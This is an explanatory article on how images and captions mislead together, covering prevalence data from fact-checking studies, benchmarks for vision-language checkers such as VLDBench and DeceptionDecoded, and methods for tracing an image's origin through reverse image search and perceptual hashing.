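# Judging whether an image and its caption mislead together: altered images, out-of-context photos and text-image contradiction

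## How an image and a caption mislead together

Image-based misinformation is false or misleading content that depends on a picture for its effect. The picture usually comes with a headline, caption, post or overlaid text. Readers rely on the words to know what they are looking at, and they take the picture as evidence that the words are true. The practice is much older than the internet. After Nikolai Yezhov, a Soviet security chief, fell from favour, retouchers airbrushed him out of a 1937 photograph that showed him beside Stalin. Editing software later made such work easy, and AI image generators can now produce a photograph-like scene from a typed sentence. Many misleading posts need neither tool because they pair an old photo with a new caption.

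An image and its accompanying text form a *pair*. The *claim* is the checkable statement that the pair as a whole leads a reader to believe, and it may not be explicit in either one. Some illustrated posts make no claim through their picture. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey by Google researchers and several fact-checking organisations, counted a picture as part of a false claim only if removing it would leave the claim incoherent, much weaker, without its evidence or absent. A stock photo of a syringe above an article about vaccines would usually fail that test.

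*Misinformation* and *disinformation* both refer to false or misleading content, but disinformation is meant to deceive. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes broad academic agreement that misinformation is content whose makers and sharers do not know it is false, though some researchers treat disinformation as a kind of misinformation. The same image and caption can be both, because someone may forward a forger's work believing it is real. So finding that a pair misleads usually does not show whether anyone lied.

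### The main faults

An *altered image* is a photograph whose content someone changed after it was taken. In one example that Dufour and colleagues collected, an editor had digitally added a shark to a photo of a flooded subway. An *AI-generated image* is made entirely by an AI tool. In March 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a picture of Iranian soldiers leading American servicemen away from a crashed stealth bomber; one of the soldiers had three hands. The two categories now overlap because AI tools can also change part of a real photo, and most published counts class these hybrids as AI images.

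An *out-of-context image* is genuine and unaltered, but the text assigns it to another time, place, person or event. *MultiCaption* (Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a photograph of an overcrowded migrant boat sinking off Libya, which the Italian Navy released in May 2016. Posts in English and Urdu later linked it to a 2023 disaster off Greece. The text can also misrepresent the kind of event, such as by calling a celebration a riot, or the image's origin, as when someone reposts a satirical image without indicating that it is satire. In a newer variant, the text presents real footage as AI-generated. Social media users did this in March 2026 with footage of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to support a rumour that he was dead.

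In a *text-image contradiction*, the text conflicts with what the picture shows. The text of one post described a zunzuncito, a hummingbird that is the smallest bird in the world, but the photo showed a chickadee figurine. Dufour and colleagues classify this example as false context, and the two categories overlap, but they differ in where the evidence is found. Anyone who knows birds can spot the chickadee from the post alone, while dating a photograph of a sinking boat to 2016 requires information from outside the post.

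The last fault can occur even when the image and caption are both accurate. For example, a photo of three ambulances outside a school might appear above the sentence "The school introduced a new lunch menu on Monday." Even if the ambulances came for a safety drill and the menu did change, readers will conclude that the food made children ill, although the caption doesn't say so. Dufour and colleagues found that misleading images often work this way, through what viewers infer from the text and pictures together.

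Checking an image and its caption separately is not enough. Suppose a dam fails this morning, and a post says: "The dam above the town collapsed today." The attached photo shows brown water pouring through a broken dam. It is real and unedited, but it was taken eleven years ago at a different dam. News reports confirm the sentence, an examination of the image file finds no sign of editing, and the words and picture both describe a dam. Yet the photo does not show today's collapse, and a reader who relies on it may badly misjudge the scale of the disaster. To detect the mismatch, a checker needs an earlier, dated copy of the photo, which is not in the post. Frade and colleagues likewise conclude from the shipwreck photo that nobody can reliably judge many such captions without the original context.

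### How common each fault is

The main historical record comes from Dufour and colleagues, who examined 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites. The oldest dated from the mid-1990s, but most appeared after 2016, when fact-checkers began to add ClaimReview, a set of tags that lets software read the claim and the verdict from a web page. Between November 2021 and November 2023, 83 trained raters in India and the United States annotated these articles in stages. They first recorded whether the false claim depended on an image, a video or audio. If the original post was still accessible and contained an image, they then recorded the type of image and how it misled. The main image stage covered 32,320 combinations of a claim and an image. Raters had to treat the fact check as true and add no verdicts of their own, so the dataset does not count a picture as AI-generated unless the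 article said it was.

About 80% of the recent claims depended on some form of media. False context was the most common way images misled in every period with enough data. Pictures that displayed a false statement as text were second, and altered or generated images were third. This ranking matches the effort involved, since a new caption requires no work on the image. In most false-context cases, the misleading caption was written on the image itself, so anyone who forwarded the picture also spread the caption. AI-generated images were a tiny part of the altered-or-generated group until early 2023, but by November of that year they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits.

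Image generators have improved greatly since those data end. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied the later years using Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. They gathered 66,135 notes on posts with images, up to January 2026. Of these, 60.2% concerned a genuine image with a misleading caption, 23.3% an edited image and 16.3% an AI-generated one. Keyword rules and an AI model assigned the labels. The researchers checked 300 of the image labels by hand and agreed with 91% to 95% of them, depending on the category.

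Those percentages combine several years, so they understate recent change. The number of AI-generated images in the collection rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect the growth of Community Notes, which expanded to cover media during 2023.

Each month the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, sends a questionnaire to the 55 organisations in its fact-checking network, and some 30 to 35 typically reply, according to an interview published by the EESC, an EU advisory committee. In October 2025, 210 of the respondents' 1,722 fact checks (12%) dealt with AI-made or AI-manipulated content, according to NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025). That was a record, and EDMO (2026) announced another for December, with 252 of 1,605 (16%). The share reached 20% in January 2026 and again in March, for which EDMO's *Disinformation About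 the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026) counted 338 of 1,690. RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026) reported that the share fell in April and May and rose again in June and July. In July it was 18% (253 of 1,397), according to Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026).

This series covers video, audio and text as well as still images, and it changes with the news. The war on Iran accounted for 39% of all fact checks in March, and propagandists on both sides used AI heavily. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists AI-generated scenes of floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September 2026.

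The rise was steeper in Full Fact's own output. Its staff suspected AI in four of the fact checks they published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025*. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues put articles involving suspected AI at 24% of everything the charity published between January 2025 and March 2026. The same count a year earlier would have given 8%. Only 33 of the 112 articles they analysed stated outright that AI was involved, and another 13 called it almost certain. Counting only those 46 would bring the share down to roughly a tenth.

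ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) also counts the faults separately, though it deserves less weight. It covers 3,876 fact-checked claims from January to May 2026, gathered through keyword searches and sorted by an AI model. It lists 1,124 cases of old or out-of-context media, 422 AI-generated images and 206 manipulated images. The first group includes video, which inflates it relative to the other two, and nearly a third of the claims targeted South Asia. Still, its ranking agrees with that of Dufour and colleagues on the main point. AI-generated images have gone from rare to routine in fact-checkers' work in under four years, but genuine photos with wrong captions remain more common in counts that compare the two.

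### Why these counts are not a random sample

None of these figures measures the share of misleading pairs in an ordinary feed, because fact-checkers choose what to check. According to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, Full Fact favours claims that bear on public debate, could hurt people, spread widely or illustrate a particular trick well. It also picks from posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. Fact-checkers often don't publish investigations that end without a clear answer, so published fact checks lean towards content that is provably false.

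The way posts are selected can also distort the mix of faults. When the image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral in March 2023, many organisations checked the same picture, and Dufour and colleagues had to remove duplicates so that such cases would not inflate the AI count. Among the posts that Chrysidis and colleagues studied, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common in the most popular 1% as in the whole collection, while miscaptioned images were slightly less common there (0.91 times). So a fact-checker who starts with whatever is spreading fastest will see more AI images than one who picks posts at random. Community Notes are also selective, because volunteers decide which posts to annotate and a small minority of them write most of the notes.

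*Synthetic Politics* (2025) examined posts on X about an election and classed 12.33% of the images as AI-generated. A tenth of the accounts that shared such images were responsible for 80% of them. Many of these pictures may have been jokes or open campaign art that deceived nobody. The 12.33% isn't comparable to EDMO's 18%, because it is a share of all images in the conversation, while EDMO's figure is a share of debunking articles.

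### What the software does, and how researchers score it

Software can do part of the checking, and much of it relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar images or texts get similar lists. A program can compare two lists with a score such as cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Frade and colleagues used this score to sort pairs of captions that other links had already connected. Pairs below 0.4 were mostly noise, and those above 0.95 were often identical. Two texts with a high score can still contradict each other. For example, "The dam collapsed today" and "The dam collapsed eleven years ago" would probably get a high score, although they cannot both describe the same photo.

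A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. Someone can show it the dam post and ask whether the caption fits. A *forensic detector* uses only the image file to judge whether someone altered or generated the picture, typically from irregularities in noise and compression that editing leaves behind. A perfect forensic detector would correctly classify the dam photo as genuine. A *checker* is an automated system that judges the image and caption together, with or without outside evidence. It may contain a VLM, a forensic detector and a search tool, but only the search tool is likely to find where the dam photo came from.

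Researchers score these systems on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. *Recall* is the share of bad items that the system flags. A *false positive* is a good item that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested several systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half real. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, flagged 55% of the generated images (its recall) and 15% of the real ones (its false positive rate). Given 1,000 generated and 1,000 real images, it would therefore flag about 550 of the first group and 150 of the second. Of those 700 flags, 550 would be correct, a precision of a little under 79%. Google's Gemma 3 caught more of the generated images (70%) but also flagged 31% of the real ones. Both models were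 right about roughly 70% of all images, even though GPT-5-mini missed more fakes and Gemma 3 flagged more real images, so overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a system tends to make. Precision also depends on the even split in this test, and it falls when generated images are rarer.

### The order in which to check a pair

A careful check starts by establishing exactly what the post claims, because the later steps test that claim. The old photo in the dam post is false evidence if the post claims to show the failure, but only a poor illustration if the post claims just that a dam failed.

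The second step is to trace the image, before examining its pixels. False context is the most common fault, and forensic detectors can't find it because it leaves no mark in the file. An earlier copy of the image may also show the true date and place, the scene before someone edited it, or that the picture began as satire. Dufour and colleagues note that a complex forensic analysis may then be unnecessary. A newly generated image has no original to find, so a failed search is a reason to go on to the next step.

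The third step is to test for alteration or generation. These tests more often give probabilities than proof, and their results are easier to interpret once the picture's history is known. Even when they suspect AI content, fact-checkers rely heavily on outside facts. In the 112 cases that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues analysed, visible glitches helped in 68, a conflict with verified reality in 63, and the absence of any credible report of the event in 60. A test can come earlier if it is quick and a positive result is strong evidence. For example, if a quick check finds a generator's watermark, there is little point in looking for the photographer.

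Comparing the caption with the image comes fourth because the caption needs to be checked against both what the image shows and what the earlier steps have established about it. The dam caption matches what its photo shows but not the photo's real date.

The persuasive features of the pair come last in the assessment, such as a shocking scene, one face chosen from a crowd, or a stereotype that the picture confirms. These are *cues*, features that make it more or less likely that a pair misleads but don't settle the matter, since accurate pictures of real disasters are frightening too. People who look at cues first tend to reach a verdict before they have examined the evidence.

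## Fixing the claim and deciding what counts as misleading

Most image-caption pairs make several claims at once, and some can be true while others are false. A checker who asks only whether "the post" is true has to combine these into one answer, and another checker may combine them differently. It is easier to split the pair into small questions first, then decide what kind of failure would make the whole pair misleading.

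### Splitting a pair into questions

An invented post has the text "The Harrow dam failed this morning, two years after its £40 million repair" and a photo of a government minister cutting a ribbon in front of a concrete dam. Five questions cover most of what a reader could take from it: what happened, where, when, who was involved, and what the post uses the image to prove.

| Question | In the text | In the photo | Evidence that would answer it |
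|---|---|---|---|
| What? | A dam failed after a £40 million repair | A ribbon-cutting | Reports from the site, the repair contract |
| Where? | Harrow | A dam with no visible name | A located copy of the photo, matching landmarks |
| When? | Failure this morning, repair two years ago | No date | The photo's first publication, repair records |
| Who? | Nobody | A minister | The photographer's original caption |
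| Image as proof of what? | Nothing stated | This minister opened the repaired dam and shares the blame | Records of the ceremony and of who approved the repair |

Some rows need splitting again. The first contains at least three statements: the dam failed, someone repaired it, and the repair cost £40 million. It also implies that the repair should have prevented the failure. If the money went on the access road and the turbine hall, the sentence is accurate but that implication is wrong. A practical rule is to keep splitting until no part of a question could be true while another part is false.

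The last row takes the most judgment because neither the text nor the photo contains the accusation. The removal test that Dufour and colleagues used to decide whether a claim depends on its image helps here. Without the photo, or with an aerial view of the dam in its place, the post still reports a dam failure and an expensive repair, but it no longer implies a charge against the minister. The accusation therefore depends on the photo, and the checker should record it as a separate claim, marked as implied. Replies under the post are useful evidence of whether readers inferred the accusation.

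It helps to write the questions down before searching. Suppose a search shows that the photo is six years old. Its age matters only because of how it affects the accusation. "Old photo passed off as new" would be the wrong finding to publish, because nobody would think that a minister cut a ribbon on the morning of a disaster. Suppose also that the dam and the minister are the right ones, but the ceremony opened a visitor centre four years before the repair ended, and a different minister approved the repair. Every word of the post is then true and the photo is genuine, but the post doesn't support the accusation, which is the only thing it adds to the news.

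A post with four correct answers out of five can still mislead, because the fifth may be the reason people are sharing it, and a count of correct answers would hide that.

### Three standards for a misleading pair

Whether the minister post counts as misleading depends on the standard. The narrowest standard requires a false statement or an altered image. Two people can check the image and the text separately and will often agree, which also makes this standard convenient for building datasets. *The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of fake news detection with VLMs, describes one such dataset, MFND, which sorts 125,000 news items into four groups: real image with real text, fake image with real text, real image with fake text, and both fake. Read literally, this scheme puts the minister post in the first group, along with honest journalism. An eleven-year-old photo of one dam above a true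 sentence about another dam would probably go there too.

The same standard is also too broad. News desks crop photos, brighten them and blur children's faces. A caption may name the wrong street without changing what a reader believes about the event. MFND includes labels for manipulation and marks the altered regions of images, which is useful for training a forensic detector but doesn't establish that an image misleads readers.

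Under a broader standard, an image and caption are misleading if together they leave a false overall impression. This covers the minister post and the image of ambulances at a school above the sentence about the lunch menu. The standard is hard to apply because the impression depends on the reader. Someone who knows the minister's career won't draw the inference, and a satirical image misleads only people who miss the joke. A checker can also invent an insinuation that hardly anyone would notice and then refute it.

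Some evidence suggests that people can apply this standard consistently when they know the facts. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed three graduate students 240 news items, each beside the accurate original, and asked whether the new version could plausibly mislead an average reader. The students' combined verdicts matched the intended labels for 99.2% of the rewritten captions and 89.2% of the generated images. But having the original made the job much easier, and a person checking a live post has nothing to compare it with until someone traces the image.

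Less obviously, the impression standard can miss false evidence when the conclusion is true. If someone adds flames to a photo of a building that did burn down, readers correctly come to believe that it burned, but they also wrongly believe that they have seen it burning. Asking separately what the image is supposed to prove exposes the problem.

The third standard requires intent to deceive. This is a poor test of whether a pair misleads, because a forged photo deceives just as well when someone forwards it in good faith. Someone might also make up a report of a dam failure to start a panic, unaware that the dam had really failed, and the report would be accurate despite the intent. Intent does matter a great deal when a platform is deciding whether to ban an account or an investigator is tracing a campaign.

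The overall impression is therefore the best of these standards for judging a pair, as long as the checker ties it to specific questions and records altered elements and evidence of intent separately. For the minister post, the checker might find that the text is accurate, the photo is genuine but from an earlier and unrelated ceremony, the implied charge is unsupported, and the intent is unknown. This finding is longer than "false", but another checker can dispute any part of it without starting again.

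### What VLDBench's labels record

Software trained on labelled examples learns the labellers' standard, which may differ from the one they wrote down. *VLDBench*, released in 2025 by Canada's Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence and several universities, is a useful example because its builders published both their definition and their instructions to the model that labelled the data. It contains 31,339 English-language news articles from May 2023 to September 2024, each with its lead image. Researchers still use it. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) trained checkers on 25,071 of these pairs and tested them on the other 6,268.

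Under the written definition, an article is likely disinformation only if it contains a verifiably false claim or a manipulated element and uses that same element to persuade the reader. The builders also say their subject is intentional deception. In practice, the definition adds a condition to the false-element standard, so it is stricter. An accurate article with an angry headline should not count as disinformation, and neither should the minister post.

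The builders gave GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that produced the initial labels, a much looser rule. They listed twelve rhetorical techniques in its prompt and told it that an article was likely disinformation if *any* appeared. The table lists all twelve, with invented examples of how a sound report on a dam failure could trigger each one.

| Technique in the prompt | Possible trigger in a sound report |
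|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | An interview with a man whose house the flood destroyed |
| Exaggeration | A resident's remark that it was the worst flood in history |
| Bias and subjectivity | An editorial demanding stricter inspections |
| Repetition | Evacuation advice that gives the same route twice |
| Loaded word choice | "Catastrophic" in an engineer's statement |
| Appeal to an unsuitable authority | The mayor's theory about why the concrete cracked |
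| Unverifiable sources | An unnamed employee of the dam's operator |
| Logical fallacies | A politician's personal attack on a rival, quoted as news |
| Conspiracy theories | A paragraph debunking a rumour of sabotage |
| Inconsistencies and factual errors | Two agencies' conflicting early death tolls |
| Selective omission | A rescue story that leaves out the repair budget |
| Manipulative framing | A feature told mainly from the residents' side |

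A capable model would let many of these examples pass, since the prompt describes several techniques as manipulative or unreasonable. But only the item on factual errors corresponds directly to the definition's "false claim". A few others, such as unverifiable sources, concern the support for a claim, and most of the rest concern how the article is written. Treating one instance as sufficient assumes that emotional and stereotyped content predicts falsehood, which is an empirical question.

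For articles with images, the prompt also instructed GPT-4o to consider whether the picture looked doctored, whether its context matched its content, whether it contained elements designed to provoke strong emotion, whether its framing might mislead, and whether it reinforced or contradicted the text. GPT-4o also had to look for subtle bias, including stereotypes, and consider whether the text and image together created a misleading impression. That last question is close to the impression standard. The question about context is the right one for an old photo with a new caption, but GPT-4o received only the article and the image, with no search results to help answer it.

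GPT-4o and the human reviewers labelled 57.1% of the articles, or about 17,900, likely disinformation. The sources included AP, Reuters, CBC, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian*, along with CBC Sports and *Golfweek*. Many of the labels much more likely record opinion, emotion or one-sidedness in otherwise accurate journalism than a false or doctored element used to persuade, which the written definition requires. If all the labels met that definition, established newsrooms would have published thousands of such articles in 16 months. The Vector Institute describes its sources as "pre-verified" and lists its reliance on them as a limitation.

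A rule that flags an article whenever any one cue fires can produce numbers like this even if each cue is usually right. If each of twelve cues misfires on 5% of sound articles, independently of the others, the chance that none misfires on a given sound article is 0.95¹², or about 0.54. The rule therefore flags about 46% of sound articles.

The 5% is an assumption for illustration, and real cues aren't independent, because an article with emotional language will often have loaded words too. If all twelve cues misfired on exactly the same articles, the rule would flag only 5% of the sound ones; if no two misfired on the same article, it would flag 60%. If the cues were independent, requiring two of them would flag about 12% of sound articles, and requiring three would flag about 2%. Those stricter rules would also miss more of the bad articles, particularly plainly worded ones. "The dam above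 the town collapsed today" contains no obvious rhetorical technique, so the checklist could easily miss a false photo paired with it while flagging an honest editorial.

VLDBench took three assessments of each item and used the majority to reduce random variation. Voting does little to correct a rule that is too broad. If three fully independent assessments each had a 46% chance of flagging a sound article, the majority would still flag about 44% of sound articles. The published prompt also required GPT-4o to give all three assessments in a single answer, so the first verdict could affect the second.

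### Why agreement does not make the labels valid

Twenty-two people then reviewed GPT-4o's labels and the reasons it gave for them. Eight held PhDs, ten were master's students, and four were specialists in areas such as media studies and political science. They settled disagreements by discussion or expert ruling. Their agreement, measured with *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.78.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, then kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If two reviewers each labeled 57% of articles disinformation at random, they would agree on about 51% of them (0.57 × 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.43). If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.51) / 0.49, or about 0.84. By the usual conventions, a kappa of 0.78 is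 good.

The main review warrants caution for two reasons. The reviewers saw GPT-4o's verdict and reasoning before giving their own, which may have biased them towards it. They also worked fast. The team says the review took more than 500 hours, and if that is everyone's combined time, they spent roughly a minute per article. The articles average 1,169 words, which takes most people four or five minutes to read.

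A smaller audit partly answers the first concern. Two experts labelled 200 items from a range of topics, outlets and dates without AI help, then settled their differences. Their labels matched the main labels on 92% of the items, with a kappa of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.88). This is good evidence that the main labels don't just repeat GPT-4o's answers.

But the auditors followed the same guidelines as everyone else, so their agreement shows only that people can apply the rule consistently (*reliability*). If the guidelines had defined disinformation as any article with an exclamation mark, two attentive reviewers could have reached a kappa of 1 without evaluating any claims. Testing whether the rule identifies disinformation (*validity*) requires evidence from outside the rule. The Vector Institute says that its labels come from fact-checked references, but the labelling procedure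 it describes has no step for looking up fact-checks of an article's claims.

Fact-checkers could test the labels fairly easily by drawing a few hundred articles labelled likely disinformation and trying to name, for each one, the false claim or manipulated element that the definition requires. If they could do this for only 30 of 200 articles, 15% of those labels would meet the benchmark's definition.

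Without such a test, GPT-4o's record on other datasets gives some indirect evidence. *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation* (2025) compared the model's verdicts with existing labels and found 81% accuracy on PolitiFact, 68% on GossipCop, 67% on MMFakeBench, 57% on AMMEBA and 23% on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. These runs had no expert review, so they don't give VLDBench's error rate. Fakeddit's builders also labelled its posts indirectly, without checking each one, so wrong labels may partly explain the 23%. Still, GPT-4o's accuracy varies so much that its verdicts need outside checks before they can serve as the truth.

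The problem affects every score on the benchmark. The best models agreed with VLDBench's labels about three-quarters of the time, but their prompts contained the same checklist and any-one rule. A high score may mainly show that a model applies the checklist as GPT-4o and its reviewers did.

### Whether a pair can reveal intent

VLDBench defines disinformation by intent, but it labels existing articles, so its labels depend on guesses about what the writers intended. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the misleading items themselves. Their benchmark, DeceptionDecoded, has 12,000 image-caption pairs, each linked to a trustworthy article about the same event.

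They started with 2,000 real news items on ten topics, leaving out any that involved identifiable people. For each item, they had GPT-4o play both malicious and honest news creators. Each creator's intent consisted of an area of society to influence, such as public health, and a written plan for doing so. GPT-4o then rewrote the caption in three ways, as a faithful paraphrase, a subtly misleading version and a strongly misleading one. It also wrote three image descriptions at the same three levels, and the image generator FLUX.1 turned them into pictures. This gave six versions of each item, four of them misleading. In one example, a caption under a photo of broken icebergs attributes the damage to secret underwater nuclear tests.

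The researchers gave 14 VLMs the image, the caption and the article, and asked whether the item was misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, caught 72% of the subtly misleading captions and 93% of the strongly misleading ones, and correctly passed 92% of the faithful ones. Images were harder to judge, and Gemini caught 53% of the subtly misleading ones and 74% of the strongly misleading ones, and passed 80% of the faithful ones. Two small models, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labeled every item as not misleading. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

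A second experiment bears more directly on intent because it removed the article. GPT-4o detected 21.8% of the subtly misleading captions from the image and caption alone, 63.4% from the caption and article without the image, and 70.2% from all three. For strongly misleading captions, the figures were 51.6%, 88.4% and 93.3% in the same order. Most of the useful information was therefore in the article, which readers of a real post don't usually have. The smaller GPT-4o-mini detected 36.8% of the subtle cases from the caption and article, but this fell to 18.8% when the image was added. Wu and colleagues suggest that a picture that fits the caption can hide the caption's conflict with the facts.

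Hints in the prompt also swayed the models easily. When the researchers added a hint that the item might contain deliberate distortions, GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading items rose from 71.1% to 87.6%. A hint that the item was reliable cut it to 29.3%. The items were the same, and the researchers had instructed the model to rely on the visual and textual evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly judged 95.9% of honest items as not misleading without a hint, but only 3.4% after the hint about distortions. Someone who asks a model like this "what is this post trying to trick me into believing?" may get an account of malicious intent mostly because they assumed it in the question.

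DeceptionDecoded has practical value as training data. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of its items. The model's macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights each class equally, rose from 28% to 59% on MMFakeBench and from 45% to 69% on FakeNewsNet. But the only training labels were "misleading" and "non-misleading". Some of the gain may also have come from the model learning to use the "misleading" label at all, since before training it had classified every DeceptionDecoded item as non-misleading.

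None of these results shows that a model can detect intent. In this dataset malicious creators always produce misleading items and honest creators always produce faithful ones, so a model can get full marks on "misleading intent" by noticing a conflict with the article. To separate intent from effect, the dataset would also need honest creators who make mistakes and malicious ones whose posts happen to be accurate. The human check doesn't test intent separately either, because the students judged whether a reader could be misled in the main test and whether an item fitted a plan they had already been given in a further test.

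One argument for intent detection is that some image-caption pairs are hard to produce by accident. For example, adding a shark to a photo of a flooded subway takes a deliberate edit. The edit is good evidence that someone wanted to change the picture, but much weaker evidence of why, since the editor may have meant it as a joke.

For ordinary out-of-context images, the obstacle to judging intent is more basic, because a mistake and a deliberate deception can produce identical posts. A hurried volunteer might mistakenly post an old photo of a dam with a sentence about today's collapse, while someone who knows exactly where the photo was taken posts the same photo and sentence. Software given only the image and caption has no basis for telling the two posts apart, however capable it becomes. It would need other evidence, such as that the second person had posted the photo years earlier with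 the right caption, ignored a correction, or discussed the plan in messages that later leaked. Without such evidence, a checker can call both posts misleading but should leave the question of intent open.

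## Tracing an image to its original time, place and event

To find an earlier copy of a photo, fact-checkers usually run a *reverse image search*. They give a search engine a picture instead of words, and it returns web pages containing that picture or similar ones. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, looked for mentions of this and other methods in about 1,700 fact-checks from organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Reverse image search was mentioned in 86% of them. Only about 2% mentioned *geolocation*, which means using what a photo shows to work out where it was taken.

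A journalists' framework called the 5 Pillars lists five things to establish when tracing an image: whether it has appeared before, who made it, and when, where and why they made it.

### Searching for earlier copies

A fact-checker first saves the post in case its author deletes it, then looks for the largest version of the image in circulation and trims off phone borders and added text. Each repost can shrink, crop or recompress a picture, and a blurry screenshot gives a search engine less to match. The original file, if someone can supply it, may contain *EXIF data*, the camera's record of the time, the settings and sometimes the coordinates. Most social media platforms strip this record on upload. Even when it is available, it needs checking, because it is easy to edit and the camera's clock may be wrong.

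The next step is to try several search engines, because their results can differ completely. *No Exact Matches Found* (Hunter, 2026) describes a search for a photo taken in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Google Lens returned no exact matches and noted that the image might be unique or not yet widely shared. Google's AI Mode, which answers in prose, put the scene in the wrong place. The Russian engine Yandex found the same image in three sizes on several websites. Hunter argues that search tools, especially Google's, now try to describe a scene before checking whether the same image exists elsewhere. Lens users therefore need to open the exact matches tab themselves.

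If searching with the whole image finds nothing, searching with part of it may work. Yandex lets users select an area to search, as MCSI's *Performing Reverse Image Searches* (2022) demonstrates. In a crowd scene, a banner or a shopfront is usually more distinctive than the crowd. Searching with a mirrored copy can also help, since people sometimes flip a picture before reposting it. Backwards lettering shows that a picture has been flipped, but many scenes look natural either way round. Fact-checkers also search for keywords that describe the scene, preferably in the language spoken where they think the image originated.

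TinEye, a reverse image search engine, can list the oldest matches for an image first. The date beside a result can mislead, because publishers sometimes add a new picture to an old article, and a ten-year-old story may have this week's photos in its sidebar. An archived copy of the page can show whether the image was there on that date.

The last step is to read the earliest credible caption, which may not be the earliest one. A photo agency's page that names the photographer, the day and the town deserves more trust than a slightly older blog post with no details. Other websites that repeat the agency's caption don't independently confirm it, however many there are.

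Showing that a caption is false takes less evidence than finding the correct one. If a post claims that a photo shows this morning's dam collapse, any copy from last year refutes the claim, even if that copy's caption is also wrong. To say which dam the photo does show, the fact-checker needs a caption that someone can confirm.

### A worked case from Ethiopia

One of the fact-checks that Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych collected was about a photo of soldiers that posts presented as a scene from the civil war in northern Ethiopia. That war began in November 2020, so finding a copy of the photo from before that month would rule the claim out.

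The fact-checkers traced the photo to the verified Twitter account of the *Addis Standard*, an Ethiopian news outlet, which had posted it on 16 August 2019. The caption identified the soldiers as members of the US Army's 2nd Battalion, 502nd Infantry Regiment. The fact-checkers concluded that the photo showed a joint US-Ethiopian military exercise at the Hurso Training Center in eastern Ethiopia.

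The photo was posted online more than a year before the war began, so it could not show the war, whoever the soldiers were. The post's caption and the location then explained what it did show. The photographer may have taken the picture well before 16 August, since a posting date gives only the latest possible date. The caption also reads like the US Army's own, so the *Addis Standard* was probably not the original source. Neither uncertainty affects the verdict that the photo is genuine and the later caption is false.

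### How software matches two pictures

This kind of search can use a *perceptual hash*, a short string of bits that changes little when the picture looks much the same. An ordinary file fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, doesn't work because changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. One simple perceptual hash divides the image into blocks and writes 1 for each block brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The number of positions at which two hashes differ is their *Hamming distance*. The table shows this method for an invented image with two rows of four blocks.

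| Version | Brightness of the blocks | Average | Hash | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 190, 60, 50 / 180, 90, 70, 40 | 110 | 11001000 | 0 |
| Bright logo in the bottom right corner | 200, 190, 60, 50 / 180, 90, 70, 160 | 125 | 11001001 | 1 |
| Mirrored | 50, 60, 190, 200 / 40, 70, 90, 180 | 110 | 00110001 | 6 |

If the software counts a distance of 2 or less as a match, it will find the copy with the logo but miss the mirrored one, although a person would recognise both at once. Unrelated images should differ at about half the positions, or 4 out of 8 here, and the mirrored copy differs at more than that.

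Eight bits are far too few. If each bit were a coin toss, the hashes of two unrelated images would differ by 2 bits or fewer about 14% of the time. With 64 bits and a proportional threshold of 16, the chance drops to about 1 in 26,000, but a search of a billion images would still return about 39,000 false matches. Longer hashes or stricter thresholds solve most of this problem, provided that unrelated images get very different hashes. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) tested six methods on a million photos from Flickr. In one method, which relies on colour, three hashes were each shared by more than 20,000 images. With PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Facebook, the distances between unrelated images clustered tightly around half the bits.

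In earlier tests that McKeown and Buchanan review, resizing and JPEG compression did little harm to most perceptual hashes, while mirroring, rotation and cropping did much more. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) reports that for PDQ, one such hash, cropping less than 5% of an image was enough to prevent a match. After a crop of about 20%, the hash was about as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. Rotation by more than about 5 degrees had a similar effect. Software can compensate by also hashing flipped and rotated versions, but this slows the search and produces more false matches.

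Embedding search compares the images' embeddings instead of their hashes. OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used model for this, on pictures and their captions, so its embeddings depend heavily on what a picture contains and less on where each bright patch lies. A mirrored photo of a dam still shows a dam, so its embedding usually stays close to the original's. The search can fail if a tight crop removes the dam, an edit replaces the main subject, or someone adds a large block of text.

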